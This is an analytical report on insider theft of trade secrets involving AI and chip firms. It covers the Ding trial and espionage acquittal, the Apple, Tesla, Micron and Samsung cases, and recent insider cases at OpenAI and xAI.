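Ding's lawyers first argued that the 105 documents were not trade secrets. More than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them, some carried no confidentiality notice, and Google had published some of the information in patents. Google had also marked a cartoon as confidential. One of the lawyers compared the documents to single pieces of a puzzle, worth little without the infrastructure on which Google had spent billions of dollars. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, thought it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to reproduce the system, or even parts of it.

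The defense's other argument was about Ding's intent. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," said Grant Fondo, another of his lawyers. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the documents to anyone, or even that he had opened them after uploading them. The law did not require such evidence, but without it prosecutors had less to show what he wanted the documents for.

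Prosecutors answered with a timeline, saying that Ding uploaded more documents when investors asked for technical details. Their expert witnesses testified that the material would let him skip much of the design of an AI supercomputer, on which Google had spent more than ten years. Prosecutors also called a computer science professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a foreign policy expert, Law360 reported, and used their testimony to show that Google's technology was valuable and that AI was a priority for Beijing.

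The jury found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts on 29 January after deliberating for about three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial. In June Chhabria rejected their claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. On 29 June he upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. The order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), left the espionage counts for a later decision.

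### Why the judge overturned the espionage counts

A person commits economic espionage only if, when taking the secret, they intend to benefit a foreign government or know that the theft will do so. Someone who copies a file for a private start-up in April and decides in October to look for government customers did not copy it for the government. The timing of Ding's copying and his contacts shows the difficulty this creates for prosecutors.

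| Period | Google's documents | Main contacts in China |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2022 | Uploads nearly 600, including 55 alleged trade secrets | Rongshu, a private start-up |
| Early 2023 to April | Uploads the rest of the alleged trade secrets | Rongshu and venture investors |
| September to November 2023 | None of the uploads in the charges | MiraclePlus, then Lingang, Chongqing officials and the Sichuan university |
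| December 2023 | Downloads the stolen trade secrets to his own computer | The Shanghai talent programme |

Prosecutors tried to close the gap by arguing that Ding had planned from the start to make his company succeed by working with state bodies, so the jury could infer his earlier purpose from what he did later. At a hearing in May, prosecutor Casey Boome said it would be "remarkable" to find that no rational juror could draw that inference. Chhabria called the inference "too great a leap", as Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets* reported.

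Prosecutors also argued that the December 2023 download was itself a theft, committed after Ding had begun dealing with state bodies. Chhabria did not see how moving stolen files to another device could count as stealing them again. At a second hearing in June, he added that prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Fondo told him that prosecutors could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences".

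On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence for every element of the crime (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*).

Besides the dates, Chhabria based his order on the lack of any indication that Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to any official. Even by autumn 2023, he wrote, the evidence suggested only an intent "to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026), Adams and Brown, two defence lawyers with no stated role in the case, cited the ruling as an example of how timing,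 and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent.

The ruling is convincing on the earlier uploads. According to the trial reporting, almost everyone Ding dealt with while he was copying was from a private company, and he approached several employers and investors before a public body.

The December download is a closer question. The statute lists downloading among the acts it covers, which gives prosecutors some support for treating it as a separate offence. They can also answer the remark about making money by arguing that a government that buys a supercomputer normally expects to benefit from it. In 2025 Chhabria himself had ruled that it was enough to allege a plan to serve public bodies, though prosecutors need less to bring a charge to trial than to prove it. They still have the problem that they did not present the download to the jury as a theft.

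### The sentence and the appeals

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, the probation office had proposed at most six, and the defence wanted three months of home confinement, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report. The federal sentencing guidelines recommended zero to six months. NDTV Profit reported that Chhabria thought that range too low for the seriousness of the theft.

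He also ordered Ding to pay about $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit, citing the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, put the fine at $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, and Soha both put it at $2,500. The lower figure is more likely, since a specialist legal reporter gave it on the day of the hearing.

At the hearing, Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "disorganized and feeble" that Atkins quoted from Chhabria's August order. The two descriptions may refer to different parts of Ding's conduct, since he copied the documents methodically but changed partners and plans several times.

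The Justice Department has appealed the acquittal, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex. A jury has already found Ding guilty of economic espionage, so an appeals court that disagreed with Chhabria could restore those verdicts without a new trial. If Ding wins his appeal, the theft convictions could be overturned as well.

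### The October sanctions

On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, an early 2023 law against foreign theft of American trade secrets. The department had first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian broker, his company and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

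The department said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets on or after 5 January 2023. That date excludes the 55 documents that Ding uploaded in 2022, so the finding must rest on what he did later. Officials made the finding without having to persuade a jury. The grounds that Associated Press reported concern the companies and their links to Ding, not any role for the Chinese government in the theft.

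MiraclePlus's role is disputed. The State Department said the programme gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, MiraclePlus denied investing, said it had received no warning, and hoped to have the sanctions lifted through "candid communication". The Wire China's account of the trial says that Ding signed an agreement on 20 November 2023 giving MiraclePlus 7% of Zhisuan. The denial and the trial account could both be true if MiraclePlus never paid, since Google discovered the theft less than six weeks after the signing. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding deceived MiraclePlus to get into the programme, which makes it seem less likely to have been an accomplice.

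China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" on 20 October and promised "necessary measures" without specifying them. It said China's progress in AI came from its own research and investment and had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The Ding case is not enough to confirm or refute that wider claim.

### The state, the damage and Google's security

The acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove a purpose involving the Chinese state, but Ding may still have had one. A court considers only the evidence the parties bring, and an intelligence agency may know things it will not reveal at a trial. The case shows that public bodies in China were willing to talk to an engineer who claimed he could rebuild Google's systems. A state-owned company might back such a person without knowing, or asking, whether he had taken documents.

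The evidence of damage is also thin. Ding put Google's secrets at risk by copying them, and Google cannot be certain that nobody else saw them. But prosecutors identified no recipient, and Zhisuan had only a handful of staff when the FBI searched his home. Before the sentencing, The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* pointed out that the recommended prison term would depend on the value the guidelines gave to the stolen material. A range starting at zero suggests the court attributed little measurable loss to the theft. Prosecutors had told the jury about a decade of work, but one copy of some of a technology's documents can do little harm even when the technology is worth a great deal to its owner.

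The trial produced more evidence about Google's security. Each day, the company recorded about three trillion data points on its employees' activity, and its software tracked six million uploads and downloads. If each of the 129 files in Ding's first upload counted as one event, they made up about one in 46,000 of the uploads and downloads on a typical day. Copying and pasting also helped Ding avoid detection. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that it removed details such as the author and the original folder, which the company's monitoring software used to recognise sensitive files.

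Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". The criticism is fair for the eighteen months after the first upload, when an ordinary employee with no special tools copied thousands of pages unnoticed, and for the December interview, when an investigator relied on a signed promise. According to the trial evidence, Google discovered the main uploads only after the outside tip, although The Next Web wrote that the company had detected the theft. Investigators then used Google's logs to reconstruct what Ding had copied and when. All this concerns Google's monitoring of documents in 2022 and 2023, and the company may protect model weights quite differently.

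Ding's lawyers had argued that Google's controls were too weak for its documents to count as trade secrets, but the jury convicted him and Chhabria upheld the theft counts. Google's precautions therefore met the legal standard for trade secrets, even though they failed to stop an employee from taking the documents.

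## Earlier cases in self-driving cars and memory chips

Companies and prosecutors accused engineers of taking technology to China well before the Ding case. The closest precedents for AI laboratories come from self-driving cars and memory chips, where development is expensive and Chinese companies recruit experienced staff from foreign rivals.

### Three engineers at Apple

Apple spent about ten years trying to build a self-driving car before it gave up in February 2024. US prosecutors have charged three of the project's engineers with stealing trade secrets.

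Xiaolang Zhang designed and tested circuit boards that processed sensor data for Apple's self-driving car. FBI agent Eric Proudfoot described Zhang's departure in *Criminal Complaint* (2018). Zhang took paternity leave in April 2018 and travelled to China. On 30 April he told his supervisor that he was resigning to be near his sick mother, and later in the conversation said he would be joining XPeng, a Chinese electric car company. The supervisor found him evasive and called in a security officer, and Apple cut off his access.

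By then Zhang had already copied the files. On 28 and 29 April he generated 3,390 log entries in one confidential database, compared with 1,484 in the nine months to the end of March. That is about 300 times his earlier daily rate. Cameras also recorded him entering two laboratories on the Saturday night and leaving with a large box. He first denied being there, then admitted taking two circuit boards and a server and sending files to his wife's laptop. Apple's investigators found a folder of about 40 gigabytes on the laptop. The original charge was based on a single 25-page file of circuit diagrams.

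Agents arrested Zhang that July at San Jose airport as he was about to board a plane to China, according to Fortune (2022). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Criminal Minutes* (2022) record that he pleaded guilty in August 2022 to one count of theft of trade secrets. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison and three years of supervised release. 9to5Mac reported that prosecutors had asked for a year. They had also asked for some leniency under a sentencing rule that rewards defendants for helping investigate or prosecute someone else. There is no public explanation of what help Zhang gave.

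*Criminal Minutes* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, set restitution at $146,984, the amount both sides had agreed on. The minutes also list property that Zhang had to give up, including confidential documents from two chip companies, Marvell and TSMC. He may have habitually kept documents he should not have had, which would make the Apple files weaker evidence of a plan to supply XPeng. Prosecutors did not charge XPeng, which denied any connection with the case in a statement quoted by the trade magazine Collision Repair.

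The second engineer, Jizhong Chen, came under suspicion in January 2019 when a colleague saw him taking photographs inside a secure work area. Prosecutors said Chen admitted taking the pictures and backing up some 2,000 files, including manuals and diagrams, to his own hard drive (Caixin Global, 2019). Chen had applied to a Chinese self-driving company without telling Apple, and said he was going to China to visit his sick father. Prosecutors said in their complaint that Apple considered disclosure of the material "enormously damaging" (Los Angeles Times, *Second Apple worker charged with stealing robocar data for Chinese firm*, 2019). Chen pleaded not guilty and had no trial date when Fortune reported on the case in August 2022.

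The third, Weibao Wang, was a software engineer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023), he accepted a job in November 2017 with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company developing self-driving cars. He waited more than four months to resign and did not tell Apple where he was going. When agents searched his home on 27 June 2018, he told them he had no plans to travel. That evening he bought a one-way ticket to Guangzhou and left before midnight. His computer equipment contained the project's entire source code.

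A grand jury charged Wang in April 2023 with six counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors did not name the company that had hired him in 2017 or allege that the Chinese state was involved. Asia Financial's *Ex-Apple Engineer Who Stole Tech For China Now At Baidu* cited a CNBC report that by 2023 he was working for Jidu, the electric car business of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Jidu was founded in 2021, so it cannot be the company that hired him in 2017.

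The evidence that stolen material may have been used is stronger against Wang than against Ding, who may never have reopened Google's documents. Most of the files in the charges were last opened after Wang had left Apple, while he was working for the Chinese company's subsidiary. Opening a file does not prove that a new employer benefited, but it makes an innocent explanation, such as a forgotten backup, less likely.

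Google let a large part of its workforce open many of the documents Ding copied, according to his lawyers. Apple restricted access to its car project far more tightly. About 5,000 of its 135,000 full-time employees were allowed to receive information about the project, and about 2,700 could open at least one of the project's confidential databases. But Zhang and Wang were among the 2,700 because they needed the data for their work. Apple logged what they did but examined the logs only after each man had resigned.

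### Tesla's suit against Guangzhi Cao

Tesla sued Guangzhi Cao in March 2019. He had worked on Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, and had left that January for XPeng, which had also hired Zhang. Tesla accused him of copying more than 300,000 files of Autopilot source code to his personal iCloud account. Cao acknowledged in a court filing that he had uploaded source code but denied stealing it.

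Tesla and Cao settled in 2021, so no court decided whether he had taken trade secrets or whether XPeng had gained from them. XPeng denied wrongdoing, and Tesla did not name it as a defendant. Two such accusations involving the same employer are grounds for suspicion, but XPeng had offices in Silicon Valley, and engineers from Apple and Tesla were obvious recruits.

### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

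Micron is the only large American maker of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. In 2015 Stephen Chen, who had run a Micron subsidiary in Taiwan, moved to UMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer. He then negotiated a deal for UMC to develop DRAM technology for Fujian Jinhua, a new state-funded Chinese company. Other Micron employees followed him to UMC, and in 2018 US prosecutors alleged that one of them had taken more than 900 of Micron's files.

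UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 to one count of theft of trade secrets and paid a $60 million fine. Prosecutors dropped the economic espionage charges against it. The Justice Department said that after UMC's computer staff found Micron material on employees' machines, Chen approved two laptops that were not connected to the company's network so that employees could keep using the material without detection.

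Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua of economic espionage and the other charges in February 2024 after a trial without a jury, according to The Star's *Chinese chip maker cleared in US criminal case* (2024). She concluded that prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data. The acquittal is consistent with UMC's plea, because UMC's admission that its employees had stolen from Micron did not establish what Jinhua, its customer, knew or did.

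Export controls had by then already hurt Jinhua more than most fines could have. In October 2018, more than five years before the verdict, the US Commerce Department put Jinhua on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying it without a licence. Chip factories depend on American equipment and engineers. UMC suspended its work on the project soon afterwards, and Jinhua did not become a significant DRAM producer. Micron settled its civil dispute with UMC in 2021 and with Jinhua in December 2023, without disclosing how much either company paid.

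### Samsung and SK Hynix

Micron's main competitors are the South Korean memory companies Samsung and SK Hynix. South Korean prosecutors have brought a series of cases over the two companies' technology, several of them involving ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker.

In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager surnamed Kim to seven years in prison for leaking Samsung's process for making 18-nanometre DRAM to CXMT. The following December, prosecutors charged ten more people, including former Samsung employees who had gone to work for CXMT. They alleged that one researcher had copied details of hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand before he left, and that CXMT had obtained SK Hynix technology through one of that company's suppliers.

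Choi Jin-seog, a former executive at Samsung and SK Hynix, founded a memory company in Chengdu, China, with investment from the city government. Police in Seoul arrested him in September 2024 on suspicion of using Samsung's technology at the company. In a smaller case, a South Korean court sentenced a Chinese former employee of SK Hynix to 18 months in prison in November 2024. She had printed thousands of pages of technical material before moving to Huawei.

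South Korean law makes it a crime to leak designated "national core technology" abroad, whoever receives it, so a conviction does not show that the Chinese government planned the leak. Local governments in China have invested heavily in memory companies, including CXMT, presumably to help them catch up with Samsung, but this funding does not by itself show that officials arranged a theft.

### DuPont's pigment and the state-owned defendants

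The most specific allegation of state direction in these cases comes from the prosecution of Walter Liew, a California engineer, which concerned titanium dioxide, a white pigment. According to *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, an analysis by the American law firm Sidley, US prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials made an efficient way to produce the pigment a priority in the early 1990s and then enlisted Liew, who recruited DuPont employees to steal the company's method. Between 1998 and 2011 he allegedly signed contracts worth about $28 million with companies in the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned steel business, which used the information to design production lines.

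A jury convicted Liew in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors had charged Pangang Group and three subsidiaries in 2012, in the first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned company under the Economic Espionage Act. The Pangang case took 14 years to reach trial.

Part of the delay came from a dispute over how to deliver a court summons to a company with no office in the United States, which helped prompt a change to the federal rules in 2016. Pangang also argued that, as part of the Chinese state, it was immune from prosecution. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in 2021 because the law on foreign immunity requires a foreign government to own a majority stake directly, and the Chinese government had no such stake in the companies. The court rejected a similar argument, based on judge-made law, in 2025.

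The Economic Espionage Act's definition of a foreign instrumentality is much broader, so a company can be close enough to its government for theft on the company's behalf to count as economic espionage, but not close enough to claim immunity. *US espionage prosecution of China's Pangang Group collapses, but caselaw endures* (Ritti, 2026) suggested that people may remember the case mainly for these rulings.

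The trial began on 7 July 2026. Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial* reported that it was due to last a month. On 13 July the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the charges permanently but gave no reason, and she agreed the same day.

Former prosecutors called the decision exceptionally rare in the Daily Journal's *DOJ's midtrial exit from Pangang case raises questions, former prosecutors say* (2026), since the government usually finds a fatal weakness long before trial. David Ryan, a lawyer quoted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ's Midtrial Dismissal* (2026), called it "highly unusual" and also commented on a late disclosure by the government. A problem with disclosure would be weak evidence of whether Pangang was guilty. Sidley pointed to the difficulty of proving conduct from decades ago in more than one country.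 The government's priorities may also have changed, though that would more likely have ended the case before the trial than a week into it.

State ownership did not make these prosecutions easy to win. It helps show who would benefit from a theft, but prosecutors must still prove that the company itself took part. They failed to prove this against Jinhua and gave up trying against Pangang. In Ding's case, they proved the theft but not the connection to a foreign state. Liew's conviction shows that prosecutors can persuade a jury of both when the defendant had years of paid contracts with state-owned companies.

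### The cases compared

The table gives the latest established stage of each case, with a date where it may since have moved on.

| Person or company accused | What they allegedly took | Chinese recipient or employer | Charge or claim | Outcome | Link to the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaolang Zhang (Apple) | Database files, two circuit boards, a server | XPeng | Theft of trade secrets | Guilty plea in 2022; 120 days in prison | None alleged |
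| Jizhong Chen (Apple) | Photographs and about 2,000 files | An unnamed self-driving company, to which he had applied | Theft of trade secrets | Not-guilty plea; no trial date in August 2022 | No espionage charge |
| Weibao Wang (Apple) | The project's entire source code, hardware descriptions | An unnamed self-driving company | Theft of trade secrets, six counts | Left for China in 2018; indicted in 2023 | None alleged |
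| Guangzhi Cao (Tesla) | Autopilot source code | XPeng | Civil suit | Settlement in 2021 | None alleged |
| UMC (Micron) | DRAM designs and processes | Fujian Jinhua, as UMC's customer | Economic espionage and theft of trade secrets | Guilty plea to one theft count in 2020; $60 million fine | A state-funded customer; espionage charges dropped |
| Fujian Jinhua (Micron) | The same DRAM technology | Fujian Jinhua | Economic espionage and related charges | Acquittal in 2024 | State funding; no crime proved |
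| Kim (Samsung) | The 18-nanometre DRAM process | CXMT | Leaking industrial technology abroad | Seven years in prison at trial, February 2025 | State investment in CXMT |
| Ten people, including former Samsung staff | DRAM process steps, some copied by hand | CXMT | Leaking industrial technology abroad | Charged in December 2025 | State investment in CXMT |
| Choi Jin-seog (Samsung) | DRAM process technology | His own company in Chengdu | Leaking industrial technology abroad | Arrested in September 2024 | Investment by the city government |
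| Former SK Hynix employee | Thousands of printed pages | Huawei | Leaking industrial technology abroad | 18 months in prison at trial, November 2024 | None established |
| Walter Liew (DuPont) | The titanium dioxide process | Pangang Group | Economic espionage and theft of trade secrets | Conviction in 2014; 15 years in prison | Officials allegedly enlisted him; contracts with state-owned companies |
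| Pangang Group and three subsidiaries (DuPont) | The same process | Pangang Group | Economic espionage | Charges dropped during trial, July 2026 | State ownership; jury reached no verdict |

### Engineers who change jobs

Most of these cases began with someone moving to a new employer. Zhang, Wang and Cao had jobs waiting at Chinese companies or their American subsidiaries, and Jizhong Chen had applied for one. The memory chip cases involve more senior people. Stephen Chen and Choi knew which documents mattered and could bring a team, so they could do more with stolen information than a single engineer could.

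The pattern is a good reason for an AI laboratory to watch what departing employees copy, but it would be a mistake to watch only their last few days. Although Zhang did much of his copying over his final weekend, one of the charges against Wang concerns alleged conduct in August 2016, five months after he joined Apple and 20 months before he left. Ding began uploading Google's documents a year and a half before he resigned.

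American companies have gained staff in the same way. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded thousands of files before leaving in 2016 to found a start-up that Uber soon bought. He pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets and was sentenced to 18 months, but President Trump pardoned him before he served the sentence. His conduct looks much like Zhang's, apart from the nationality of the next employer. An engineer who wants to impress a new boss or keep his own work has a motive to copy files wherever he is going. The cases are therefore better evidence of the risk that engineers in valuable industries will take files when they change jobs than of a Chinese strategy.

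### Whether the recipients gained

There is little sign that the self-driving car cases helped anyone. XPeng later sold cars with driver assistance, but no public evidence traces its software to Apple or Tesla. Apple never sold a car, so even a complete copy of its source code would not have given a competitor a working product. The restitution Zhang agreed to pay is small compared with the "enormous" damage Apple feared from Chen's files, but restitution covers losses that can be documented, and a rival's advantage is much harder to document than the cost of an investigation.

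If Pangang paid Liew anything like $28 million, it evidently considered DuPont's process valuable. A payment by the recipient is better evidence of value than an estimate by the victim, who has a reason to give a high figure.

CXMT is the strongest example. South Korean prosecutors say it used Samsung's technology to become the first Chinese company to mass-produce 10-nanometre-class DRAM, in 2023. It has since become the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. If the prosecutors are right, stolen methods helped create a serious competitor in an industry that three companies had dominated.

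How much they helped is less clear. CXMT also had billions of dollars in state investment, technology licensed from the bankrupt German memory company Qimonda, imported equipment and many lawfully hired engineers. Samsung had begun mass-producing DRAM of this class in 2016, and CXMT took about seven years to follow, even with the alleged help. Nobody can observe how long it would have taken without that help, but saving two or three years would be worth a great deal in a market this large.

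UMC was developing memory chip technology for Jinhua, and UMC employees had Micron's secrets, but the project stalled when American equipment suppliers withdrew. This suggests that export controls on chips can limit the value of stolen AI training methods. The comparison is loose, however, because Chinese AI companies already have many chips and can rent more abroad, whereas Jinhua lost access to tools it could not replace.

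### How far the comparison reaches

Training methods are the AI secrets most like a DRAM process. Both consist of many small choices that took years of experiments to find, and an engineer can carry either one out in notes. Software that monitors downloads would not have caught the Samsung researcher who allegedly copied manufacturing steps by hand. The memory chip cases are therefore reasonable evidence about the threat to algorithmic secrets.

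These cases are much weaker evidence about model weights. Weights are a finished product that the recipient could use at once, and none of the accused took anything like that. CXMT had to adapt Samsung's process to its own factory and then improve it until enough of the chips worked. Apple wrote its code for a particular car. A company with stolen weights and enough chips could have the model running in days or weeks, so CXMT's seven years are a poor guide to how quickly a thief would benefit.

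The weights are also harder for an individual to steal. Zhang's 40-gigabyte folder fitted on a laptop, but a one-terabyte model would be 25 times as large. Apple had to give 2,700 people access to its databases so that they could work, whereas few of a laboratory's staff need access to the weights file.

Theft of weights might also be harder for outsiders to notice. Memory chips are sold openly, so Samsung's engineers can buy one of CXMT's and take it apart. A company or government that ran a stolen model only for its own purposes would have no product for anyone to examine. But the thief would have less time to profit. Samsung's process was still worth using seven years after its introduction, while newer models usually overtake a frontier model within a year or so.

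## Insider cases at AI companies since 2025

In the best-known insider case at an AI laboratory since Ding's, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, on 9 October 2026. He had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. The case involves no Chinese company, and prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room used by OpenAI's executives.

He faces one charge, of using or trying to use "an electronic, mechanical, or other device to intercept oral communications". It carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Prosecutors can prove it without showing why he wanted the recordings or who would have received them.

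### The recorder at OpenAI

OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Its contents were encrypted. Executives often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments in that room, and Alfozan had no permission to attend those discussions. The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) identified the device as a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card. A Chinese company makes the board, but such boards are on general sale, so its origin is not evidence of a link to China.

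Prosecutors also rely on events before and after the discovery. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reported that a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife allegedly contained questions about building, installing and hiding recording equipment. On 5 October, cameras allegedly showed Alfozan entering the room and checking behind the television. Later that day, security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

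OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to identify the engineer. The company had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to CNA's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested by FBI for planting covert recording device*.

Officials presented the arrest as a national security matter. FBI Director Kash Patel said Alfozan had hidden the device to capture "sensitive communications about the company's super intelligence technology", and called protecting such technology one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities". Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, spoke of prosecuting people who "seek to steal our technology", although his office had not charged Alfozan with theft.

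William Pernik, then Alfozan's lawyer, told The National that the allegations seemed "wholly out of character". He stressed that his client was charged under a recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or working as a foreign agent, and objected to the attention paid to Alfozan's birthplace.

### The evidence of a Saudi link

Prosecutors cited Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia when they argued against bail. He, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets there for 12 October. Metz and Mekelburg reported in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit Alfozan for an AI project in the kingdom, and that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay his entire bond. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October, doubting that Alfozan would lose anything if he fled.

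His lawyers answered some of this. Alfozan had been a permanent US resident since 2020 and had travelled between the two countries 20 times in five years. He was about to start parental leave, and immigration rules required his wife to leave the country by 12 October.

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. In a filing on 23 November, prosecutors said they had found more than 160 hours of recordings on his personal laptop, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times, has the fullest account. He allegedly recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September and photographed a confidential document describing a deal with another company. If so, he had been recording for weeks before OpenAI found the recorder, and finding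 it within about two days of its installation was less of a success than it first appeared.

Earlier filings alleged that he had repeatedly used Codex, an OpenAI work tool, to look for details of the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Prosecutors also said he had been in touch with the communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha.

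These contacts are weaker evidence than they may sound. OpenAI was itself meeting Saudi officials, and the minister attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco. OpenAI's only Saudi employee could easily have taken an interest in such visits. Secret recordings of meetings, if he made them, are harder to explain innocently. Even without technical secrets, they could help someone negotiating with OpenAI by revealing its plans. But the employee might also have wanted to impress a future employer, and his lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer.

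In the week before the filing, prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reported that Tse agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said.

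At the same hearing, a prosecutor said Alfozan had trade-secret material on his computer. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier statement, because possessing a trade secret is not a crime in itself.

Prosecutors objected that the defence "appears to presume, without support, that the government's investigation is complete", according to a CNBC report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

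In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia by passing on private information about the kingdom's critics. The case shows that Saudi officials have been willing to recruit insiders at American technology companies, but it does not show that they recruited Alfozan.

### An xAI engineer and a job at OpenAI

In August 2025 xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, accusing him of taking trade secrets before starting a new job at OpenAI. Li is a Chinese citizen (Çelebi 2025, *xAI sues former engineer to stop him from joining OpenAI*), but OpenAI, which allegedly stood to benefit, is an American company.

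Li resigned three days after selling about $7 million of xAI shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI says a routine security review after he left found that he had copied files, and had deleted logs and renamed files to hide the copying. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* reported that, according to xAI, he then admitted the theft in a handwritten document with his criminal lawyer present.

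xAI has accused him of taking its "entire code base". If that is right, his case is closer than Ding's to what AI laboratories most fear, because it concerns the software behind a leading AI model, not designs for data centres. A judge issued a temporary restraining order against him in September 2025. Li was then also facing a criminal investigation, and his lawyer worried that complying with parts of the order could force him to incriminate himself, as Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported.

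That month xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired at least eight xAI employees to gain access to secrets and had encouraged Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, to steal code. OpenAI replied in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI itself had acquired, used or known about the secrets.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI amend it. xAI asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused, saying the company should have looked into the facts before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). On 15 June she dismissed the amended suit for good.

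The judge found that xAI had "failed to sufficiently allege a connection" between OpenAI and any theft by the former employees, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would be enough if they were true, so the ruling does not settle whether Li took the code. It shows how hard it is to hold a new employer responsible for what a recruit brings along, a difficulty that also helped Fujian Jinhua in the Micron case.

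### Apple and OpenAI accuse each other

Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu, on 10 July 2026. Tan is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. OpenAI is developing consumer devices and has hired roughly 400 people from Apple, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself to Blame in Trade-Secret Fight*.

By the end of November, Apple claimed to have identified at least 481 stolen trade secrets. It alleged that Tan had moved tens of thousands of confidential files and his whole work email account to a personal computer, and had obscured confidentiality markings on documents. Mekelburg, in *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*, reported that Apple's lawyers called their findings so far "the tip of the iceberg", the phrase Aschenbrenner had used about Ding. Both were arguing for a position, and neither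 could know how much remained undiscovered.

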